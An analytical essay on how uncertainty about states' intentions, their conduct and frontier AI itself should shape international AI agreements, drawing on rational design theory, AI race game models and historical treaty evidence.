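# Uncertainty about states' AI intentions and uncertainty about AI itself in the design of international agreements

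## Three things states can be unsure of, and what each asks of an agreement

Rational design is the theory that states deliberately shape their treaties and organizations to solve particular problems of cooperation. The political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal set it out in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, published in the journal *International Organization* in 2001, to explain why major institutions differ so much. Membership ranges from a few states to almost all of them, and some institutions have real operating responsibilities while others are little more than a place to meet. The three political scientists attribute these differences to the problems states face: the temptation to cheat, quarrels over who gains most, the number of states involved, and uncertainty.

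A government considering an agreement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, can be unsure what other governments want, what they are doing, and how the technology will behave. It also has to decide whether to admit any state that accepts the terms or to set entry conditions that keep out states with unwanted aims. How much those conditions achieve depends on which uncertainty is causing the problem, because a government can know that its partner means well and still not know what an AI system will do.

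### Behavior, the state of the world, and preferences

Koremenos and colleagues define uncertainty as the extent to which actors lack full information about others' behavior, the state of the world, or others' preferences. These three unknowns correspond to the choices, consequences and preferences that make up any strategic situation.

Uncertainty about behavior means not knowing what another state has done or is doing. The authors' example is an agreement not to pursue technologies associated with biological or chemical weapons, where some states may have no way of knowing whether others are complying. An equivalent in frontier AI would be an agreed ceiling on the computing power used to train a model. A government that respects the ceiling may be unable to tell whether a rival is exceeding it in an undeclared data center.

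Uncertainty about the state of the world is uncertainty about the consequences of a state's own actions, other states' actions or what an institution does. It can be scientific and technical, or political and economic. The authors give the example of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which several states claim. Any settlement has to allow for the fact that no one knows how much oil lies there or what it will be worth. In the case of AI, suppose two governments agree to release only models that have passed a common set of safety tests. Each may comply fully and know that the other does too, yet neither may know whether a model that passes the tests will do as its users tell it once it is in wide use.

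Uncertainty about preferences means not knowing what another state wants. In an arms competition, it is hard to tell whether a rival seeks only its own security or is, in the authors' words, "greedy and expansive". They ask whether India tested nuclear weapons to gain at Pakistan's expense or to defend itself against China. Similarly, a state that builds large data centers for frontier AI may fear falling behind or may want a lasting military advantage, and the data centers serve either aim. Asking a government what it wants does not settle the question, because it can have reasons to misrepresent its aims in words or actions.

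Game theorists often treat ignorance of the world and ignorance of another player's aims alike, as "incomplete information". Koremenos and colleagues separate them because they have different implications for the design of an agreement. The distinction also clarifies the fear that a partner will cheat. In *Rational Design*, the concluding article of the same project, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) observe that a state that cannot see what another is doing fears that the other might be cheating, while a state that does not know the other's preferences fears that the other prefers to cheat. Inspections can address the fear about conduct, but a state needs a different kind of evidence to judge another's preferences.

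The scheme's simplifying assumption that states know their own preferences may fit AI poorly. A government that cannot foresee what advanced systems will do may not yet know which agreement it would want. In that case, some of what looks like uncertainty about preferences is uncertainty about the technology.

### What the theory expects states to do

The theory links each kind of uncertainty to features of an agreement through a set of conjectures. The authors call them conjectures because they drew on formal models for the reasoning but did not derive the statements formally. Each conjecture describes how one feature of an agreement should change when one problem grows and everything else stays the same. Five of them concern uncertainty, and the authors' labels are a convenient shorthand for them.

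| Label | When states are more uncertain about | They are expected to choose |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | preferences | more restrictive membership |
| C1 | behavior | more centralization |
| C2 | the state of the world | more centralization |
| V3 | the state of the world | more individual control, such as a veto |
| F1 | the state of the world | more flexibility |

Centralization means giving a common body tasks such as gathering information, monitoring or settling disputes. It need not involve any power to punish. It helps with uncertainty about behavior (C1) by supporting reciprocity. States that deal with one another over a long period can sustain cooperation by reciprocating it and retaliating against violations, but only if they can tell which has occurred. When observation is poor, their joint gains shrink. A central source of information can report who did what and help states judge whether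 a breach was intentional or excusable, which matters because retaliation for an honest mistake can start a feud.

When states are unsure about the state of the world (C2), a common body helps by pooling what they know. States coordinate scientific work in Antarctica, and international economic organizations carry out research whose cost their members share. But a state may benefit from everyone's information and still have reasons to withhold its own. Part of the common body's job is to structure the exchange so that members share more honestly. States could easily be just as reluctant to share information about the capabilities of their most advanced AI models.

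V3 and F1 rest on the assumption that states are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average value. A state that cannot foresee an agreement's effects will want some protection against being outvoted and ending up with a bad result. A veto gives a single state that protection, and a large-majority requirement gives it to a group.

Flexibility lets states benefit from an agreement without committing to terms that may turn out badly. Some provisions deal with temporary shocks without changing the agreement. An escape clause, for example, lets a country suspend an obligation during a surge of imports. Other provisions provide for renegotiating the whole agreement. Commodity agreements typically expired after five to seven years and had to be renegotiated. The Antarctic Treaty made renegotiation easier after thirty years. Until then, the parties could change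 the treaty only by unanimous consent. Afterwards, individual states could press for renegotiation under majority rule, by which time everyone better understood the treaty's costs and benefits.

These provisions carry risks, because states can use an escape clause beyond its purpose or hold out for a larger share during a renegotiation. Flexibility also does not make every agreement possible. Where uncertainty is high and the expected benefits are low, the authors expect risk-averse states to avoid committing to rigid institutions at all. They also allow that uncertainty about the state of the world may make cooperation easier under certain conditions. One possible explanation is that states have less reason to fight over a rule when they cannot predict whether it will favor them.

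### Screening by the price of entry

M2, the conjecture about preferences, is the one that would justify choosing members carefully. It relies on screening, which means setting membership conditions that states with unwanted aims will find too burdensome to meet. Ideally, a state that values the organization's goals joins, while a state that hopes to enjoy the benefits and break the rules stays out. Accepting the conditions is then a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's aims because a state with other aims would not accept the burden. The idea comes from economics, where Michael Spence used it to explain how education can show an employer an applicant's quality.

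Suppose, using invented figures, that membership is worth 10 to a state that means to keep the rules and 6 to a state that means to break them. If entry costs 8, only the rule-keeper joins, so each state's decision reveals its type. Game theorists call this outcome a separating equilibrium. If entry costs 3, both join and the existing members learn nothing about either. As Koremenos and colleagues write, "When the price of membership is too low, membership is not informative." If entry costs 12, both stay out, and again the members learn nothing.

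In practice, states usually have to make domestic reforms to join. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires applicants to bring key economic rules into line with its own. NATO, the Western military alliance, asks for more. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2003), describes entry criteria that included democratizing, establishing civilian control over the military, and resolving border disputes and tensions with neighbors over ethnic minorities. He interprets these criteria as a way to separate states seriously interested in cooperation from those with exploitative motives. Koremenos and colleagues regard refusal to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a strong signal too, and they note that states unwilling to commit to it have generally declined to sign rather than signed and disobeyed.

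Screening works only if joining is more worthwhile, given the burdens of entry, for the states that members want to admit than for those they want to keep out. In frontier AI, the opposite could be true. If members shared advanced models or the research behind them, a state planning to exploit that access might value admission the most, and stricter entry requirements would drive away sincere applicants first. Whether screening can work for AI therefore depends partly on what benefits membership would bring.

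A state's willingness to accept inspection by a body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency is also evidence about its goals, even before an inspector has found anything, according to a footnote to the paper's discussion of centralization. An open agreement with demanding inspections could therefore provide some of the evidence that a selective agreement gets from its membership conditions.

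### What choosing members cannot do

Koremenos and colleagues write that membership rules "may mitigate uncertainty about preferences but not about the state of the world", a limit on screening that is central to the case of AI. They do not develop the point, but the reason follows from how screening works. An applicant that accepts demanding membership terms shows how much it values the agreement's goals, but this produces no knowledge about oil reserves, the climate or the reliability of an AI model. A group made up entirely of well-meaning states can still share a mistaken belief about a technology and act on it together.

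A selective group might still learn faster about the technology if its members trusted one another enough to exchange sensitive findings, but the learning would come from the exchange, which the entry conditions would only have made easier. Selection could also slow learning by excluding states with useful evidence, such as reports of how their own systems had failed. The authors acknowledge similar conflicts between design features. For example, a severe temptation to cheat is a reason to have fewer members, while a severe dispute over how to divide the gains is a reason to have more.

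Excluding a state also does not stop its actions from affecting members. The authors observe that exclusion works well for alliance guarantees, which members can withhold from outsiders, but badly for limits on gases that damage the ozone layer, because it is virtually impossible to stop outsiders from benefiting from others' restraint. Excluded states may also evade or undermine the rules. An AI accident might resemble the ozone case if its effects crossed borders. Members could then learn from a good screen which states to worry about, but they would be no safer from those states.

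### A dispute over beef, and how the mixture varies

Real disputes usually involve more than one kind of uncertainty. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of European restrictions on American beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It was unclear whether the Europeans were protecting consumers' health or farmers' profits (uncertainty about preferences) and whether the hormones did any harm (uncertainty about the state of the world). Labeling the imported beef and letting shoppers decide would have been a simple compromise, but doubts about whether anyone could monitor the labeling (uncertainty about behavior) were an obstacle.

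The authors treat the scientific question as resolved once a panel appointed by the WTO ruled that the hormones posed no health threat. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *WTO Says No Reason to Ban Treated Beef*, similarly reported that the 1998 appeal ruling found no scientifically proven risks. But the legal finding was more limited. According to the complainant's own account, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, the appeal judges faulted the ban because it bore no rational relation to the risk assessments the EU had performed. The European Commission welcomed the outcome and stressed that the judges had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions, while upholding the requirement to base such a measure on a risk assessment.

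The ruling did not bring the two sides to a common view either. According to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analyses for the US Congress, they continued to disagree over the scientific evidence, and the European ban remained in place. The United States imposed retaliatory duties in 1999 on goods worth $116.8 million a year. A 2009 memorandum then widened duty-free access to the European market for beef produced without certain growth hormones. It required certification of how producers had raised the cattle, which the parties could check without agreeing on whether the hormones were dangerous. The episode is a caution for C2, since a central body can decide a case without persuading states about the underlying facts.

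The mix of uncertainties differs from one field to another. Koremenos and colleagues contrast environmental problems with the later years of the Cold War. In environmental problems, uncertainty about the state of the world is enormous and mostly scientific, while uncertainty about preferences is much smaller. In the later Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union knew a good deal about each other's forces but remained significantly unsure what the other wanted. Given their conjectures, the researchers expect an environmental agreement to rely on shared research and on terms that members can revise, and superpowers in the position of the late Cold War to look for evidence of each other's aims that requires some sacrifice to provide.

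### Which case frontier AI resembles

With frontier AI, rival governments suspect one another's motives, as the superpowers did, and struggle to foresee the technology's effects, as environmental negotiators often do. If resolving uncertainty about preferences would improve states' decisions the most, the theory favors a selective agreement with demanding conditions for joining. If uncertainty about the technology matters most by that test, the theory favors joint research, vetoes and revisable terms, and screening for good intentions would address the lesser problem. If uncertainty about behavior matters most, the theory favors common monitoring.

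The 2001 article does not discuss AI. It comes closest in a passage on trade in cloned human organs, which the authors use as an example of a novel issue with no suitable organization. They ask whether membership should be limited to countries with advanced medical industries, and whether the rules in such a "rapidly developing area" should be firm or easy to change. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) drew on the rational design tradition to compare fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions. They coded how each admits members, how formal its organization is and which principles it emphasizes, and found that some require members to share certain values while others are open to any state. Their coding does not measure which uncertainty the designs respond to, so applying the five conjectures to frontier AI is an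 inference that needs testing.

In their concluding article, Koremenos and colleagues accept the political theorist Alexander Wendt's criticism that they treat uncertainty as risk, meaning that they assume states know the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them. They reply that states do not build extensive institutions without understanding the problem they face, and that much of the early negotiation over global warming went into reaching a shared understanding. If governments cannot yet list the ways frontier AI might go wrong, they may be at that earlier stage, where the conjectures give less guidance about what to sign.

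## Formal theory: when learning a partner's intentions is worth more than learning about the technology

Governments that can assign even rough probabilities to what might go wrong with frontier AI can compare their unknowns to see which one dominates, though the answer depends on how they define "dominates".

### Three meanings of "dominates"

An uncertainty may dominate because states know least about it, because most of the expected harm (each possible loss multiplied by its probability) comes from it, or because resolving it would improve states' decisions the most. Decision theorists call that improvement the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the decision-maker learns the answer before choosing.

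Ignorance alone is a poor guide to designing an agreement. A government may not know which company will release the next leading model, but the answer is worth nothing to its negotiators if it would sign the same treaty regardless. Expected harm is a better guide because it draws attention to large losses, but it can still mislead when the government can do nothing to reduce them.

The value of information is a useful measure for designing agreements because screening, joint research and revisable terms are all ways to get information or act on it. A government can compare them by asking how much the resulting knowledge would change what it does.

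The result is an upper limit because it assumes that the government learns the truth with certainty, free of charge and in time. In practice, screening lets some bad applicants through, and a testing program may report its results too late.

### A worked illustration

The figures in this example are invented. A state is considering a joint AI project with a partner. The project would bring the state a benefit of 20, and an accident would bring it a loss of 100. The state thinks the partner will follow the safety rules with probability 0.8. It also does not know whether the technology is manageable, meaning that following the rules prevents accidents, or unmanageable, meaning that accidents can happen anyway. If the state refuses the project, it gains and loses nothing.

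In Case A, the two kinds of technology are equally likely. In Case B, the probability that the technology is unmanageable is only 0.05, but a partner that breaks the rules has an even chance of causing an accident with either kind.

| Chance of an accident | Partner keeps the rules | Partner breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, manageable technology | 0 | 0.1 |
| Case A, unmanageable technology | 0.3 | 0.5 |
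| Case B, manageable technology | 0 | 0.5 |
| Case B, unmanageable technology | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In Case A, the average chance of an accident is 0.15 with a rule-keeper and 0.3 with a rule-breaker. Weighted by the chance of meeting each, the overall risk is 0.18. A state that goes ahead without learning more therefore expects to lose 18 to accidents, which leaves the project worth 2.

If the state could learn the partner's type first, it would go ahead with a rule-keeper, for an expected gain of 5, and refuse a rule-breaker, avoiding an expected loss of 10. The average result would be 4, so this knowledge adds 2. If the state could learn about the technology first, it would go ahead when the technology was manageable, for an expected gain of 18, and stop when it was not, avoiding an expected loss of 14. The average result would be 9, so this knowledge adds 7. Once the state knows about the technology,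 learning the partner's type adds nothing, because the state would admit even a rule-breaker if the technology were manageable and refuse even a rule-keeper if it were not.

In Case B, going ahead without learning about either the partner or the technology is worth 8.8. Learning the partner's type first adds 6.0, because it lets the state avoid a partner with whom it would expect to lose 30. Learning about the technology adds only 0.7.

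This reversal requires both changes between the cases. If the probability that the technology is unmanageable fell to 0.05 but rule-breakers were no more dangerous than in Case A, the state would admit even a known rule-breaker, so learning the partner's type would be worth nothing. If rule-breakers became more dangerous but that probability stayed at 0.5, learning about the technology would still be worth more, at 5 compared with 4. In Case A, learning about the technology is worth exactly 5 more than learning the partner's type, however likely the partner is to keep the rules.

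The example also shows that an uncertainty can dominate in one sense but not in another. Suppose the project in Case A brought 60 instead of 20. The state would be just as uncertain as before, and would still expect to lose 18 to accidents, 17 of it from the possibility that the technology is unmanageable. But it would go ahead whatever it learned, because even the worst combination of partner and technology leads to an average loss of only 50. Learning about either one would therefore have no value for the decision.

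### When a refused partner builds the system anyway

The analysis so far assumes that a refused partner does not build the system. A partner with its own laboratories might instead build it alone, exposing everyone to the same risk of an accident and sharing none of the benefit. Screening then adds nothing in either case, because the state does better to admit the partner whatever its type. In Case A, the state expects to lose 10 by admitting a known rule-breaker and 30 by refusing it. In Case B, the expected losses are 30 and 50, respectively.

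Knowledge about the technology keeps some of its value if the state shares it. When tests show that the technology is unmanageable and the state shares the findings, a rule-keeper stops, and both sides avoid a project with an expected loss of 10. This happens with probability 0.4 in Case A and 0.04 in Case B, so sharing the findings adds 4 and 0.4 respectively. A rule-breaker continues anyway, and the state continues too, because leaving would give up the benefit without lowering the risk. Findings that the state kept to itself would add nothing, because the partner would build either way. Intentions therefore still matter, mainly because they determine whether a partner will respond to evidence.

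These results assume that admitting a partner gives it no new power to do harm. The assumption fails if members receive chips, research or model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) that they could not get elsewhere. Excluding a rule-breaker would then make it less dangerous, so screening would regain some value. With these figures, refusal is better if exclusion lowers a rule-breaker's chance of causing an accident by more than 0.2, because the avoided loss then exceeds the lost benefit of 20. The chance would have to fall from 0.3 to below 0.1 in Case A, and from 0.5 to below 0.3 in Case B. A reduction this large is more likely if the excluded state depends on the members' technology than if it can build its own.

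### What a rival can do

The illustration covers one state's decision and takes the partner's conduct as given. In models of AI races, each competitor chooses knowing that the other is choosing too. In several of these models, the rival's capability is unknown.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an influential early model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates its assumptions. Each team has a capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the world avoids disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds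 a rival's victory. If there is a disaster, everyone receives zero.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman solved this game under three information conditions: no team knows any capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows them all. With full knowledge, the winner's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.8, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster, while one that is ahead by 0.8 chooses complete safety.

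In the model, giving teams more knowledge of their position can raise the overall risk. Additional competitors also raise it by narrowing the leader's average margin. With full knowledge, maximum enmity and capabilities of up to 0.5, the formula gives a disaster risk of 83% for two teams and 92% for five.

The assumption that the highest score always wins is strong, because research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it in a model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state *i* defeats state *j* with probability

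e^(*m·kᵢ*) / (e^(*m·kᵢ*) + e^(*m·kⱼ*)).

The parameter *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of victory, and when *m* is 50, the same lead gives 99%. Low decisiveness represents a technology that no one quite knows how to build, so a weaker team may stumble on the answer first, while high decisiveness represents one whose remaining steps are clear.

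Emery-Xu and his co-authors also compare unknown, private and public capabilities. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge except when the race is highly decisive. The race for the atomic bomb shows the danger of not knowing a rival's capabilities, because American uncertainty about Germany's progress favored speed over caution. The paper cites Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

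The effect of a capability gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to minimize its dangers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize this work as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high.

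A rival's capability overlaps with all three kinds of uncertainty but fits none of them neatly. It is not what the rival wants, something the rival has done, or a consequence of anyone's action. Yet a state's spending gives clues to its capability, and a state that does not know even its own capability is partly unsure how the technology works. The poor fit matters for design because the conjecture that doubts about behavior call for a central source of information rests on the assumption that states cooperate better when they see more. If publishing close rivals' progress leads them to cut safety, a common body might do better to report whether members follow the safety rules without revealing who is ahead.

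### Whether a rival will hold back

Other models assume that states know how dangerous the technology is and focus on whether they can trust each other. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman consider a race to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. They borrow two assumptions from advocates of such a race: the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that under these assumptions, racing invites a preventive attack, makes losing control of the system more likely and more damaging, and concentrates power within the winning state.

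They conclude that rivals face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect only if the other defects. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing. When only one side races, it receives 2 and the other receives 0. (On the usual reading, their printed table reverses these last two payoffs, but only this order matches their description of the game.)

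A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman infer that even far from perfect verification could sustain cooperation, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. Whether outsiders could detect a secret project is a separate, factual question. But the required level of trust also depends on what happens to a state that holds back alone. If that state lost 20 instead of receiving 0, it would need to be about 72% confident that its rival would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman's premise that a state without superintelligence would be at the mercy of one that had it suggests a heavy loss.

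In another of their examples, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese success as no better than losing control, so it builds. It would decide not to build if it had evidence that China would almost certainly hold back, or that the chance of losing control was 30%. Which evidence is worth more depends on how likely each finding is, which the example does not specify.

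The trust dilemma depends on beliefs about the technology. A government that expects to keep control of superintelligence may prefer to race even when its rival holds back. Convincing such a government that the danger is real could change what it wants from an agreement, so some apparent differences in intentions might disappear if governments agreed about the risk.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), an economics paper, separates doubt about what a rival is doing from doubt about what type of rival it is. In its model, two firms advance a technology, and each can stop permanently at any time. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends in a known way on how far the leader has gone, and it disappears once both stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to countries. The model measures transparency by how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped,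 and trust by how likely the firm thinks its rival is to be rational rather than a type that never stops.

When firms see each other's decisions immediately and know that both are rational, they stop by a definite point, provided the risk eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If firms learn of each other's decisions to stop slowly enough, both may race until disaster. To isolate the role of trust, Fudenberg and Koh consider a setting in which each firm would stop immediately if the other did too. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

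This is strong formal support for attending to intentions, because trust can make the difference between survival and disaster even when the hazard is known. It is weaker support for restrictive membership, because a firm that never stops remains dangerous even if it is excluded from an agreement. In this model, it helps if rational rivals can recognize one another, which suggests that costly signals can be useful even where exclusion achieves nothing. Faster detection can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. This can undo an early stop until detection becomes faster still.

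### How dangerous the race is

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh's second model, shows when trust can matter. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and the danger can grow as that gap widens. The firms can race at full speed, pause, or pace themselves so that capability advances only as fast as safety research.

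The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race from the safety boundary, and on where it falls relative to two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. The speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of development is *g*, the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit is *α*, and the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it is *β*. In one example, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, no equilibrium in the main analysis keeps two level firms pacing permanently. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 1, the pacing strategy remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not.

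Two governments might not know whether the effective hazard is 0.3 or 0.9. At 0.3, assurances about the rival would not produce a lasting slowdown, because each side could do better by racing. At 0.9, the outcome would depend on what each side expected the other to do. By learning about the technology, the governments could therefore find out whether efforts to build trust could succeed. This inference goes beyond the paper, which assumes that firms know the hazard and have identical, openly known aims.

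A delay in observing a rival's internal models has similar effects. Joint pacing fails at any delay if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and is possible at every delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it can depend on the delay being short. But with hidden development, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every level of hazard, so expectations about the rival still matter even when the technology is very dangerous.

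*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, includes a parameter for technological uncertainty in a model where two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, a figure derived from surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins. The model produces one of four "worlds", depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far ahead one state is and how much winning matters. Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. In Trust, the states may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.

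The table shows results calculated from the formulas in the preprint's appendix for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest. Costs are multiples of the value of winning safely, and *σ* is the parameter for technological uncertainty.

| Risk of catastrophe from racing | *σ* | Cost above which a mutual pause is stable | Cost above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
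| 5% | 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| 15% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The states are in the Trust world when the cost falls between the two values in each row. Doubling *σ* narrows that range considerably, because cutting corners no longer makes victory likely. Raising the risk of catastrophe widens the range. A mutual pause becomes easier to sustain, but a state becomes less willing to pause alone, because in the model taking greater risks also increases speed. Expectations about the rival therefore matter over a wider range of costs when racing is more dangerous.

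The parameter *σ* measures how loosely a lead in capability determines the winner, much as low decisiveness does in the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. Roussel and his co-authors describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always succeeds. Their analysis also holds the risk from racing at 15%, so it does not address what states would gain from discovering whether the true figure was 5% or 30%. None of these race models compares the value of that discovery with the value of learning a rival's aims.

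### When shared ignorance makes agreement easier

Knowing more is not always an advantage in a negotiation. Two states that cannot tell which of them will win a race may both want insurance against losing, but a state that knows it will win doesn't need any. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. A deal would give each side 5,000.

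The essay assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a state, whether from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. To such a state, the gamble is worth no more than a guaranteed 100 units, so a promise of 5,000 is far better. The gain from a deal shrinks as the odds move away from even. Both sides would accept an equal split only if the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

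This result depends largely on the assumption that states dislike risk. A state that cared equally about every unit would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and gain nothing from the equal split. The two sides must also agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each rejects an equal split, although at least one of them must be wrong. A state that privately knows it is ahead also has a reason to refuse, and its refusal may reveal that it is ahead.

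An early agreement also has to hold after the uncertainty that made it attractive is gone. Once one side becomes confident that it can take nearly everything, it has a strong reason to break its promise, as Forethought acknowledges. The essay suggests that the two powers might grow at the same pace, monitoring each other's capabilities closely enough to retaliate before either could get far ahead, or might set an expiry date for the deal.

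Some agreements do not depend on firms being ignorant of one another's capabilities. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the Armstrong model, under which AI developers promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits. The clause leaves losing firms less badly off and reduces the pressure to cut safety. When no leader has yet emerged, some version of the clause often guarantees full safety and leaves every firm better off. But the range of clauses that firms would rationally join is often wider after everyone's capabilities become public, and firms that learn their position rarely want to withdraw.

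The two results differ because Forethought's deal divides a prize among states, while Bova's also reduces the chance of a disaster that would leave the winning firm with nothing. A state that knows it is the likely winner loses interest in sharing the prize, but a firm that knows it is ahead may still have a reason to join Bova's deal. Uncertainty about who will gain can therefore help states agree, but states that are unsure whether they share a danger may see no reason to make a deal. In Case A of the illustration, a government that could not tell whether the technology was unmanageable would go ahead with the project.

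### The case of deliberate misuse

Many harms from AI would be deliberate, which is the strongest reply to the claim that screening for good intentions addresses the wrong problem. A state might use a reliable AI system to attack its neighbors or control its own people, and even perfect knowledge of how the system worked would not reveal whether the state meant to do so.

Case B can represent this situation if the harm that a rule-breaker causes is misuse. If the probability of unmanageable technology falls from 0.05 to zero, there is nothing left to learn about the system. Going ahead without learning anything is then worth 10, and learning the partner's type still adds 6. Progress on safety might even increase the relative importance of intentions, because the effects of a system that does exactly what its users say depend more on who those users are. In a related point, Katzke and Futerman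 argue that a superintelligence that remains under control could give the few people in charge of it unprecedented power over their own country.

The reply establishes that intentions matter, but screening must still reduce an ill-intentioned state's ability to do harm. It can do this when membership gives access to dangerous systems that the state could not build or steal. Excluding a state that already has such systems may only remove a way to inspect them. Where the danger comes from terrorists or criminals, a well-intentioned government may still fail to keep a model out of their hands. Katzke and Futerman mention malicious use by non-state actors as a reason for strong verification even when governments trust one another.

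Misuse also involves technical unknowns, such as how much a model helps attackers and whether defenders can keep up. If a state learned that a model helped attackers little, it would have less reason to screen for hostile aims. If the model helped them a great deal, the state could restrict access to it and still invite every government to accept common safety rules. The misuse argument therefore supports choosing carefully who receives dangerous capabilities more directly than it supports limiting who may join an agreement.

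## The record of past international agreements

A model can show when a government would benefit from learning its partner's intentions, but historical evidence is needed to tell whether governments design institutions on that basis. The 2001 project on rational design included eight studies of actual arrangements, on subjects including prisoners of war, river pollution, air travel and NATO.

### How the conjectures fared

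Koremenos and colleagues asked the contributors to test whichever of the sixteen conjectures were most relevant to their cases. Their table of results lists 37 findings, of which 25 (nearly 70%) were strongly positive and four (about 11%) strongly negative. Another three gave weak support and five went against the conjecture with some qualification, so about a quarter of all the findings were unfavorable.

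The conjectures about uncertainty did better than the rest.

| Conjecture | Studies that tested it | Supported | Not supported, with qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2: doubt about preferences, restrictive membership | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C1: doubt about behavior, centralization | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C2: doubt about the state of the world, centralization | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| V3: doubt about the state of the world, individual control | 2 | 2 | 0 |
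| F1: doubt about the state of the world, flexibility | 5 | 5 | 0 |

(The authors' text speaks of thirteen confirmations in fourteen tests, but their table lists fifteen tests.)

Both unfavorable results come from John Richards's study of aviation after the Second World War. Pairs of governments agreed on routes, market entry and passenger numbers. An airline association set fares and fined airlines that did not follow them, but every country had to agree to the fares on major routes. Richards concludes that states dealt with an unpredictable market through vetoes instead of a stronger central body. Air transport mattered to national security and prestige, and states kept their individual control even as more countries took part. Frontier AI may matter to governments for the same reasons. If so, they might insist on vetoes and resist the common research body expected under C2.

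### Membership that informs and reassures

The project's main surprise was about M1, the conjecture that states restrict membership when the temptation to cheat is severe. All three studies that addressed M1 contradicted it. Koremenos and colleagues had expected members to exclude cheats, but they note that institutions rarely expel anyone.

Exclusion can also defeat the purpose of an agreement. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach studied environmental problems in which some states cause the harm and others suffer it. If German factories dump chemicals into a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement without Germany does not reduce the pollution. The Dutch do better to include Germany, if necessary by paying it to stop. A state whose AI developers expose other countries to accidents is in Germany's position, and those countries have a similar reason to include it.

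One paper concluded that membership in a group works mainly by providing information and assurance. Entry criteria help members pick good partners and affect how much outsiders trust the group. In James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war, states that joined signaled that they accepted common standards, and this signal was more useful when more states joined.

The project counts Morrow's study as one of the two that support M2. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of “Rational Design”*, objects that these treaties do not restrict membership, since the only states outside them chose not to ratify. Morrow's study can still support the narrower claim that a government reveals something about its aims when it declines to join an open treaty. But Duffield's objection leaves NATO as the only selective organization among the project's evidence for M2.

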